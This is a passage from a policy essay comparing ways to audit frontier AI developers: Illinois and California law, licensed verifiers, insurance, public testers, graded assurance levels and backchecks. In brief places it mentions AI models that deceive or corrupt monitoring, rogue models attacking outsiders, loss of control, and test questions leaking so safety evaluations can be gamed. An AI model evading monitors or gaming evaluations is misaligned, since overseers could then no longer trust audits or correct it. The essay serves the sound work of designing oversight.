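*A scope or standard that misses the hazard.* The Illinois law's biggest weakness is probably that its audits could miss a hazard, because auditors will judge a company partly by standards the company wrote itself, as auditors of Europe's platforms do. The June draft of SB 813 would have addressed this by having a state commission publish both minimum standards and more demanding ones. Under the final law, IVOs propose their own methods, and the agency considers existing standards when it decides which IVOs to designate. That gives a young field room to improve, but two IVOs could test the same model in very different ways.

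Illinois gives auditors a legal right to information, which the evaluators who worked inside OpenAI did not have, but auditors may still get too little access. The act refers to "materials" and does not mention testing models or interviewing staff, so a company could argue that documents are enough.

Anthropic has proposed wider rights for evaluators. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the plan Anthropic released in June 2026 would let evaluators use a developer's most capable models and question the company. They could generally publish anything that wasn't confidential, including complaints about how the company had treated them.

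The Illinois act also does not protect employees who talk to an auditor. It covers only certain safety staff who report a danger or a violation to state or federal authorities, or to specified people inside the company. After the dismissals at OpenAI, an employee could reasonably hesitate to tell an auditor where to look.

*Loss of the agency's own expertise.* Illinois can charge developers for the cost of running the law, which gives it money for technical staff. Its emergency management agency will also receive summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, which could help officials learn. In California, audit reports go to the audited company. IVOs also report to the state each year, but on their methods and funding rather than what they found at each developer, so officials could supervise auditors for years without reading their findings.

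An agency may be unable to replace a bad auditor. The Illinois act gives the state no power to remove or fine one. California can remove an auditor from its register after giving it a chance to correct the problem, but the cost of registering could keep some small specialists out of the market, leaving fewer replacements. The rule for accountants makes entry easier for large accounting firms, which have plenty of auditors but not necessarily people who can test a frontier model.

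*Responsibility can be split so that each party relies on another.* The Illinois act requires the agency and the attorney general to review reports of critical safety incidents but doesn't require them to review the audits. Each could assume the other had read Larch's report, and neither would have to explain publicly why it did nothing.

A clause on federal law requires Illinois to let developers comply by following federal rules if those rules require audits at least as strict as the state's and match its other safety requirements. This would spare companies a second audit, but it works much like deemed status for hospitals, and Illinois would then depend on federal officials to notice bad auditors.

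California's complaint system resembles New York City's. The agency can investigate an auditor after receiving an allegation, but the people most likely to notice a careless audit are employees of the auditor or its client. AB 1405 protects the auditor's employees if they report misconduct. It doesn't provide for inspections or repeat audits, so without a complaint the agency may learn little about the quality of an audit.

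### What California's experts proposed

The report Newsom ordered, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, would fill several of these gaps if legislators adopted it. The Government Operations Agency prepared it with the state's emergency services office and four outside experts, and the governor announced it on 18 November.

The proposals would have the state set baseline safety standards and require developers to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). IVOs would need a licence. They would turn the state's standards into test procedures, have sufficient access to models and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Without redactions, Larch could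 no longer hide the dates from the officials who had to decide what to do.

The state could revoke the licence of an IVO that lacked independence or expertise. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the experts also recommended that California consider having officials assign evaluations to auditors, instead of letting developers choose them. Random assignment was part of the package that reduced false reports in Gujarat. The California proposal is only to consider assignment, which might not be random. Neither the governor's summary nor CalMatters mentions routine backchecks.

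Another proposal would extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. Developers would have 48 hours to report critical safety incidents, instead of 15 days.

The experts would also put a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors, to fund CalCompute, a public computing service. This could slightly discourage thorough audits. At a rate of 10 per cent, for example, a developer would pay $60,000 on a $600,000 audit and $200,000 on a $2 million one. A flat charge on each developer could raise the same money without making a longer audit more expensive.

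One proposal would let state officials order an immediate shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of a model. According to UA.News, the order would take effect before a court reviewed it, but the developer could challenge it and ask for a temporary injunction. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and the emergency services office would investigate after each order. The state could also limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI.

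This power would not help much in a case like Larch's, where a company skipped a safeguard but no catastrophe was imminent. In such a case, regulators would need smaller sanctions, such as an order to repeat the test before anyone used the model again.

None of these proposals has legal force without new legislation. California's legislators could introduce bills when they returned on 7 December, but Newsom was about to leave office, so his successor, Xavier Becerra, would probably have to sign any resulting law. Becerra had supported funding for CalCompute during his campaign.

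## Whether AI audits would repeat the older failures

Illinois's first mandatory audits of frontier AI developers are more than a year away, so predictions about how they will work rest largely on comparisons with the oversight of aircraft, bonds, hospitals and melons. Such comparisons are weaker evidence than a trial or a repeat inspection, partly because writers can usually find an industry that supports their argument.

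### Testing the comparison

Brundage and colleagues cite Underwriters Laboratories, the long-established testing laboratory for electrical goods, as evidence that companies will pay for certification if customers avoid uncertified products. Gabriel Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, wants insurers to do the checking and points out that fire insurers backed the laboratory when it started. Both are right about the laboratory, but frontier AI doesn't yet have an equivalent of either those customers or the fire insurers.

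Writers also draw different lessons from the failure of credit-rating agencies before 2008. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, stress that the law shielded the agencies from liability and that the government did not formally oversee them. Keller Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, stresses that a bank could take its business to a more compliant agency. Hadfield and Clark's explanation is a reason to license and supervise auditors, while Scholl's is a reason to distrust any system in which developers choose their own auditors. The studies described earlier support both explanations, since ratings rose when bond issuers began paying for them, and public inspection improved company audits even though clients still paid for those.

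An old audit failure is more likely to recur in AI if its cause was not specific to its industry. Pressure from paying clients has distorted checks on chimneys, bonds and car exhausts, which have little else in common, so it will probably distort AI audits too. The remedies will probably transfer less reliably. Gujarat's backchecks worked because a second team could measure the same chimney and trust the reading, and AI auditors may not have a measurement that dependable.

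### What makes AI harder to audit

A limit on soot can stay useful for decades, but in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) doubt that an AI standard written today will be good enough in a year, because new models gain unexpected abilities and people put old models to new uses. In early 2023, for example, a program called AutoGPT combined several copies of a language model to carry out plans with many steps. Developers' internal audits had not tested for this because people had assumed that a model that only wrote text could not do it. An AI auditor may therefore have to anticipate a hazard that someone creates after the audit, whereas the auditor at Jensen Farms could see the washing water.

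Tests also become less reliable if their questions leak into training data, because a model may then score well only because it has seen the answers. Manheim and colleagues give the example of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI secretly had access to the questions and many of the answers, which could have distorted the results even if it didn't train on them. In a safety test, a developer that knew the questions could train its model to refuse exactly those requests.

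Brundage and colleagues note that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, because giving a model a new tool or loosening a filter can change how dangerous it is.

Auditors would depend heavily on each client because there are few frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues write that in other professions, a client that provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of an auditor's fees may threaten the auditor's independence. If all clients paid equal fees, an auditor would need at least ten to meet the 10 per cent limit, or seven to meet the 15 per cent limit. If three auditors split six frontier developers evenly, each would have two clients and would lose half its income if either left. Auditors could reduce this dependence by also working for smaller AI companies.

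Having few clients also weakens competition. Hadfield and Clark concede that two or three companies could not sustain a competitive market of private regulators. *Both eyes open* (2023), a mathematical model of such markets, starts from the idea that there might be far fewer regulators than AI companies, but there could be about as many regulators as frontier AI companies.

Secrecy makes reputation a weaker check on auditors. Kosher certifiers stayed careful partly because customers telephoned them about mistakes. The public can't read detailed tests of whether a model helps people make a pathogen, and probably shouldn't be able to, so a careless tester could keep a good reputation for years.

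The people whom frontier AI puts at risk are often not its customers. Weil argues that paid product testing works because the buyer of a toaster is usually the person it might burn, but a rogue AI model might attack a company that had never used it. Scholl adds that some buyers might prefer a developer with a lenient verifier, because that developer could concentrate on features. Mining dams also endanger people who aren't customers, and the dam at Brumadinho collapsed after an auditor had certified it as stable.

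Finally, no auditor could pay for the worst losses. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that a fairly thorough audit would cost $1 million or more. Illinois calls damage catastrophic at $1 billion, a thousand times that fee. Brundage and colleagues fear that auditors facing claims for such losses would decline to examine the riskiest systems, and they propose legal protection for auditors who follow established best practices.

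### What may make it easier

A developer can save an exact copy of a model and its settings, so two teams could test the same copy without arguing about whether a fault had appeared between their tests. The two sides could have that argument when CMS compared state inspections of hospitals with the Joint Commission's. Someone would still have to confirm that the saved copy matched the model in use.

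Repeat tests can still disagree by chance. If a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of runs, a team should see about five cases in 100 runs, but an equally careful second team has about a 12 per cent chance of seeing two or fewer. With 1,000 runs each, the teams should see about 50 cases, and a count of 20 would almost certainly mean they had tested differently. Running a model another 900 times is usually much easier than visiting a factory again.

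Auditors are dependent on AI developers because there are so few of them, but the small number also makes backchecks affordable. Gujarat's regulator had about 20,000 plants to monitor. An agency responsible for six frontier developers could repeat part of every audit every year.

Many current evaluators are nonprofits, so they have no shareholders to satisfy. This is only limited reassurance, because in the older cases the Joint Commission and the organ transplant network's contractor were nonprofits too. The advantage may also be temporary. Hadfield and Clark expect that once licensing creates a market, today's nonprofit evaluators will either attract much larger donations or become companies with investors.

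The table separates what the sources claim from what is inferred here.

| Feature of frontier AI | Claim in the sources | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Immature measurement | Standards and tests date quickly (Manheim and colleagues) | Some hazards may appear only after the audit |
| Few clients | Competition may fail (Hadfield and Clark); auditors may depend on one client (Brundage and colleagues) | The same small number makes frequent backchecks affordable |
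| Rapid changes | Audit results can expire within weeks (Brundage and colleagues) | A yearly audit would often describe a replaced system |
| Secrecy | Some test results could help attackers (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*) | Reputation will discipline testers less |
| Harm to outsiders | Customers demand too little safety (Weil) | Dams are a closer comparison than household goods |
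| Very large losses | Auditors may refuse the riskiest work (Brundage and colleagues) | Fines and damages alone will not deter bad audits |
| Repeatable tests | A second auditor could redo an audit (Brundage and colleagues) | Disputes about timing should be rarer than in hospitals |
| Nonprofit evaluators | Some may become companies (Hadfield and Clark) | Nonprofit status is weak protection against leniency |

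### Licensed verifiers in competition

Hadfield, a law professor, and Clark, who works at Anthropic, argue that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, and that industry bodies with the skill lack the democratic authority to decide how much risk the public should bear. They propose "regulatory markets", in which a government would set the required outcome and license several private regulators, and every developer would have to hire one. Each regulator would choose its own methods. The government would measure the results and could suspend or revoke the regulator's licence.

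They apply this to biological weapons. A panel of government-appointed experts would license a testing company only if its methods gave "high confidence" that a model wouldn't help terrorists make certain toxins. The panel would decide what counted as high confidence and raise its demands as it learned more. Because the licence is supposed to guarantee quality, the testing companies would compete on cost and efficiency.

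According to Weil, the policy writer Dean Ball has argued for a similar system, which he compares to bank supervision, and the nonprofit Fathom has turned Ball's version into model legislation. Scholl notes that developers could choose whether to join Fathom's scheme, and those that joined would gain some protection from lawsuits. Unlike Hadfield and Clark's regulators, Fathom's verifiers could not impose any meaningful penalty without cutting off their own income.

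A market could draw money and engineers into testing. Hadfield and Clark doubt that public employees would have the incentives or support to invent new methods, whereas investors could back several competing ones. One private regulator could also hold licences in several countries, which would spare developers some duplicate checks without requiring governments to agree on every standard.

In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, and Hadfield (2026) use the summer's hacking incidents to make their case, arguing that the public learned of them only because the companies disclosed them. The claim is overstated for the attack on Hugging Face, whose own security team had noticed suspicious activity. It fits Anthropic's case much better, because the company found the break-ins months later, when it reviewed its records. An outside verifier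 would have helped only if it had also been reading those records.

Scholl objects that verifiers would behave as the rating agencies did. They would meet only the government's minimum and compete for clients on speed and price. A penalty that might arrive a decade later would not outweigh the business they would lose by being strict today.

Hadfield and Clark reply that the government could revoke licences, and that verifiers would have a reason to expose rivals who cheated. Their reply is persuasive where the government can see results. If self-driving cars overseen by one private regulator crash twice as often as other self-driving cars, officials will soon know. But a catastrophe involving frontier AI should be so rare that officials might learn almost nothing from a regulator's record.

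If each of six developers had a 1 per cent yearly chance of causing a catastrophe under lenient verifiers and half that under strict ones, the chance of a decade without a catastrophe would be 55 per cent with lenient verifiers and 74 per cent with strict ones. Because such a decade would be likely either way, the government would have to judge the quality of the tests themselves. If it could not, competition on price would lead verifiers to offer the cheapest test that kept a licence.

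### Insurers as checkers

Weil would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer would have to pay the claims if it underestimated the danger, and would lose the developer's business to a cheaper rival if it exaggerated. The insurer could hire the same specialists as a licensed verifier, or pay an outside evaluator, who would then answer to a client that wanted an accurate assessment. The government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers could pay, which Weil thinks it could do without deciding which models are safe.

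Developers would buy insurance for a year at a time. The insurer would reassess the risk after a large new training run or if a model showed an unexpected ability. Sceptics say that insurers lack the data to price such policies, but Weil replies that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before either had a history of losses. Insurers could charge more when a model was hard to evaluate, which would give developers a reason to be open.

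Weil accepts that the largest losses are a serious problem. An insurer can lose no more than the policy limit, or its own capital if that is smaller, so it has little reason to worry about damage beyond that point. If Larch, the invented developer whose engineers used a model before testing was complete, had a policy that paid up to $2 billion, its insurer would have little reason to worry about damage above that amount.

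| Possible accident | Yearly chance | Damage | Expected damage per year | Expected insurance payment per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 1% | $1 billion | $10 million | $10 million |
| Catastrophic | 0.1% | $500 billion | $500 million | $2 million |

The insurer expects to pay $12 million a year, although the expected damage is $510 million. A precaution that halved only the catastrophic risk would prevent $250 million of expected damage a year but save the insurer just $1 million. If the precaution cost $5 million, neither Larch nor its insurer would have a financial reason to pay for it.

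Weil's best reply is that the same precautions often reduce both risks. If the $5 million precaution halved both, it would save the insurer $6 million, and the insurer could persuade Larch to take it by offering a lower premium. Better security against theft and stronger barriers around a model under test plausibly reduce both risks, but some safeguards against catastrophe may not reduce ordinary claims.

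He suggests several additions for damage that private insurance cannot cover. If one developer caused a catastrophe, every developer could owe a share of the cost, as American nuclear operators do after a reactor accident. Taxpayers could share extreme losses, as they do for terrorism. Courts could also award large punitive damages after a near miss, based on the catastrophe that almost happened. Insurers would have to disclose their risk assessments and face liability for false ones, and public officials would keep monitoring risks that premiums did not reflect.

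The government would still need expertise for that last task, though less of it. Insurance also works only as well as liability law does, because an insurer has no reason to prevent harm for which a court would not hold the developer responsible. Claims can easily fail, as the neighbour of the paint factory found.

Insurance and licensed verification may be easier to combine than their supporters' arguments suggest. Freedman and Hadfield expect independent verification to help insurers enter the market, because insurers now lack assessments they can trust. Developers would have less influence over the verifiers if insurers then chose and paid them.

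### Public testers for the most sensitive work

Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing systems in fields such as nuclear cybersecurity, aviation, medical software and company accounts. They found that public bodies usually did more of the auditing where outsiders could suffer severe harm, the risk was uncertain, claims were costly to verify and the information was sensitive. Public bodies also did more where a few firms dominated the market. Private auditors did most of the work on company accounts and radio devices.

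They conclude that governments should participate directly in the most sensitive AI tests, especially those that require access to a model's internal workings or could reveal how to make a weapon. Government staff could work with publicly appointed specialists. Private auditors, under public oversight, could handle management practices, most security reviews and standard tests that need only ordinary user access.

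The study is useful for showing who does what, but Stein and colleagues did not measure which systems worked best. They describe public bodies as heavily involved at every stage in aviation, yet the FAA had delegated most of the 737 MAX's certification tasks to Boeing. A public body can formally control an audit system while a delegate does most of the checking.

Staffing is the main practical objection. Stein and colleagues scaled the staff of other public bodies to an American AI industry worth $25 billion in 2024. They arrived at 100 to 200 people based on medical devices, 600 to 900 based on aviation and 1,250 to 2,000 based on nuclear cybersecurity. The nuclear estimate starts from about 40 employees, so scaling it up would greatly magnify small errors. They call the estimates rough and acknowledge that the demand for audits may not grow with the industry.

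A government that took on only the most dangerous tests at a handful of companies might need far fewer people than these figures suggest, but it would still have to compete with developers for them. Brundage and colleagues have a different concern, that giving one institution most of the power over AI oversight would be risky in itself. Private auditors with different incentives could notice what a government tester missed or preferred not to publish.

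### Graded levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues prefer a profession of private auditors under public oversight, much like financial auditing. They want auditors to examine the whole company, because a safe public model is little evidence about a more dangerous one that only employees use. They also propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

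| Level | Time and access | What it could still miss | Estimated cost | When it might be possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks with several versions of one system, plus some internal information | Gaps between documents and practice; secret systems; deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already possible in January 2026 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months with deeper access to systems, logs and records, and interviews with staff | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
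| AAL-3, high | Several years of continuous monitoring, with full access to every model and the right to examine anything | Deception that corrupts the monitoring or involves several parties | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks designed to catch active deception, including hardware inspections and unannounced visits | New methods of evasion; tampering by chip suppliers | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

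An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-3 auditor could report that the company had no undisclosed training runs above a certain size. AAL-4 is meant to be strong enough to verify a treaty between rival countries. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

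On this scale, Transluce's planned six weeks at OpenAI look closer to AAL-1. Apollo's four months are long enough for AAL-2, but its restricted contact with employees could keep it below that level.

Such labels would help prevent a narrow audit from passing as a broad one. But many people wrongly think that a financial audit guarantees the absence of fraud, and a developer could advertise that it had been "independently audited" without mentioning the level. The levels also don't stop a developer from choosing a lenient auditor at any level.

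Deeper access may create a new conflict because AAL-3 relies on a lead auditor who stays for several years, and the factory studies found that auditors reported fewer violations when a member of the team had visited the factory before. Brundage and colleagues would add other auditors and an oversight body that reads the full reports. Changing the lead auditor while keeping some specialists might also retain knowledge of the company and end some of the friendships between auditors and staff.

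### Taking the choice away from developers

Brundage and colleagues accept that banning fees that depend on the audit's result is not enough, because an auditor may still want to be rehired. They want progress towards other payment models by the end of 2026. Anthropic also favours pooled or government funding in the long term. If developers paid into a common fund and the state assigned the auditors, an auditor would no longer risk losing a client by being strict.

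Scholl argues that random assignment would destroy the competition that is supposed to make licensed verifiers improve. If every verifier receives the same share of the work, none gains by inventing a better test.

The state could preserve some competition by giving more work to auditors that did well in backchecks. With three auditors, for example, the most accurate might receive 50 per cent of the assignments, the second 30 per cent and the third 20 per cent. Auditors would then compete to satisfy the state instead of the developer. Gujarat's accuracy bonuses created a similar incentive, though nobody has tested such a scheme on AI audits.

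Assigning auditors to developers requires enough qualified auditors. If only two teams can test a model's knowledge of dangerous biology, a lottery between them offers little protection, and both teams will soon know every developer. Someone must also control the fund, and if developers could cut its budget after a harsh report, they would regain much of the influence that pooling was supposed to remove.

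### Who polices the verifiers?

Weil thinks licensing recreates the problem it is supposed to solve. To keep verifiers honest, a public body must be able to challenge technical judgements and resist powerful companies. If a government could reliably build such a body, he argues, it would have much less reason to outsource the work.

Hadfield and Clark argue that a government would have to supervise perhaps five or ten private regulators instead of, say, 1,000 AI companies. That would greatly reduce the government's workload in an industry with 1,000 companies, but not at the frontier, where five regulators might oversee six developers.

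Repeating only a sample of audits can still save labour. Suppose each audit occupies ten specialists for half a year. A government would need thirty specialists to audit six developers itself in a year, but only ten to repeat two of the six audits. At $1 million each, the two repeat audits would cost about a fifth of the American testing centre's $10 million budget. But the ten specialists would need to be as skilled as the thirty to find what the first auditor had missed.

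Other parts of a backcheck need less skill. If an auditor reports that a particular request makes a model produce working attack code, an engineer can repeat the request and run the code on an isolated computer, which is much easier than discovering the request. An official with general training can also check whether the auditor ran the tests it billed for, interviewed the people it listed and received the documents it asked for. Such checks would catch an auditor who invented results, as some in Gujarat did.

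A clean report is hard to verify because an inspector who checks only the paperwork can't tell whether the model was safe or the test was poor. Backchecking therefore needs less expertise than full inspection only when its purpose is to confirm that the auditor did the work honestly. Checking whether the auditor missed a danger takes fewer experts than a full inspection, but they need to be just as skilled.

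Stein and colleagues are more optimistic about generalists. They found that public bodies could rely more on general skills when they oversaw private auditors than when they tested products themselves. But their figures are mixed. Technical specialists made up at most a fifth of the staff in the securities case, but 70 to 90 per cent in accounting, where private firms do most of the auditing.

The government could get some of the expertise by hiring a second licensed evaluator to repeat the first one's work. Evaluators might go easy on each other if they expected to swap roles, so officials would need to choose the second one unpredictably and pay it themselves.

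An agency could also test auditors by giving them a model in which it has planted a flaw. The test would be easy to mark, but making the flaw realistic and disguising the test would be hard. An auditor who finds half of such flaws has only a 3 per cent chance of finding five in a row. An auditor who finds 90 per cent of them has a 59 per cent chance, so even a good auditor would often miss at least one flaw in five tests, and a single miss would be poor grounds for revoking a licence.

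Brundage and colleagues would have a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB police the auditors. It could pay staff more than the civil service does, repeat audits and remove auditors' accreditation, but the government would approve its standards. A significant share of its board would come from outside both the AI and auditing industries, and several governments could appoint members. Manheim and colleagues also want a permanent standards board, mainly so that audit methods can change as quickly as the models do.

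Such a body would answer part of Weil's objection, because it could hire experts whom an ordinary agency could not afford. It would still need political support to penalise a powerful company's auditor. Hadfield and Clark admit that their model cannot make up for a lack of will to regulate. ICE and CMS both had evidence of poor inspections and did little with it, and the findings from a backcheck of an AI audit could likewise go unused.
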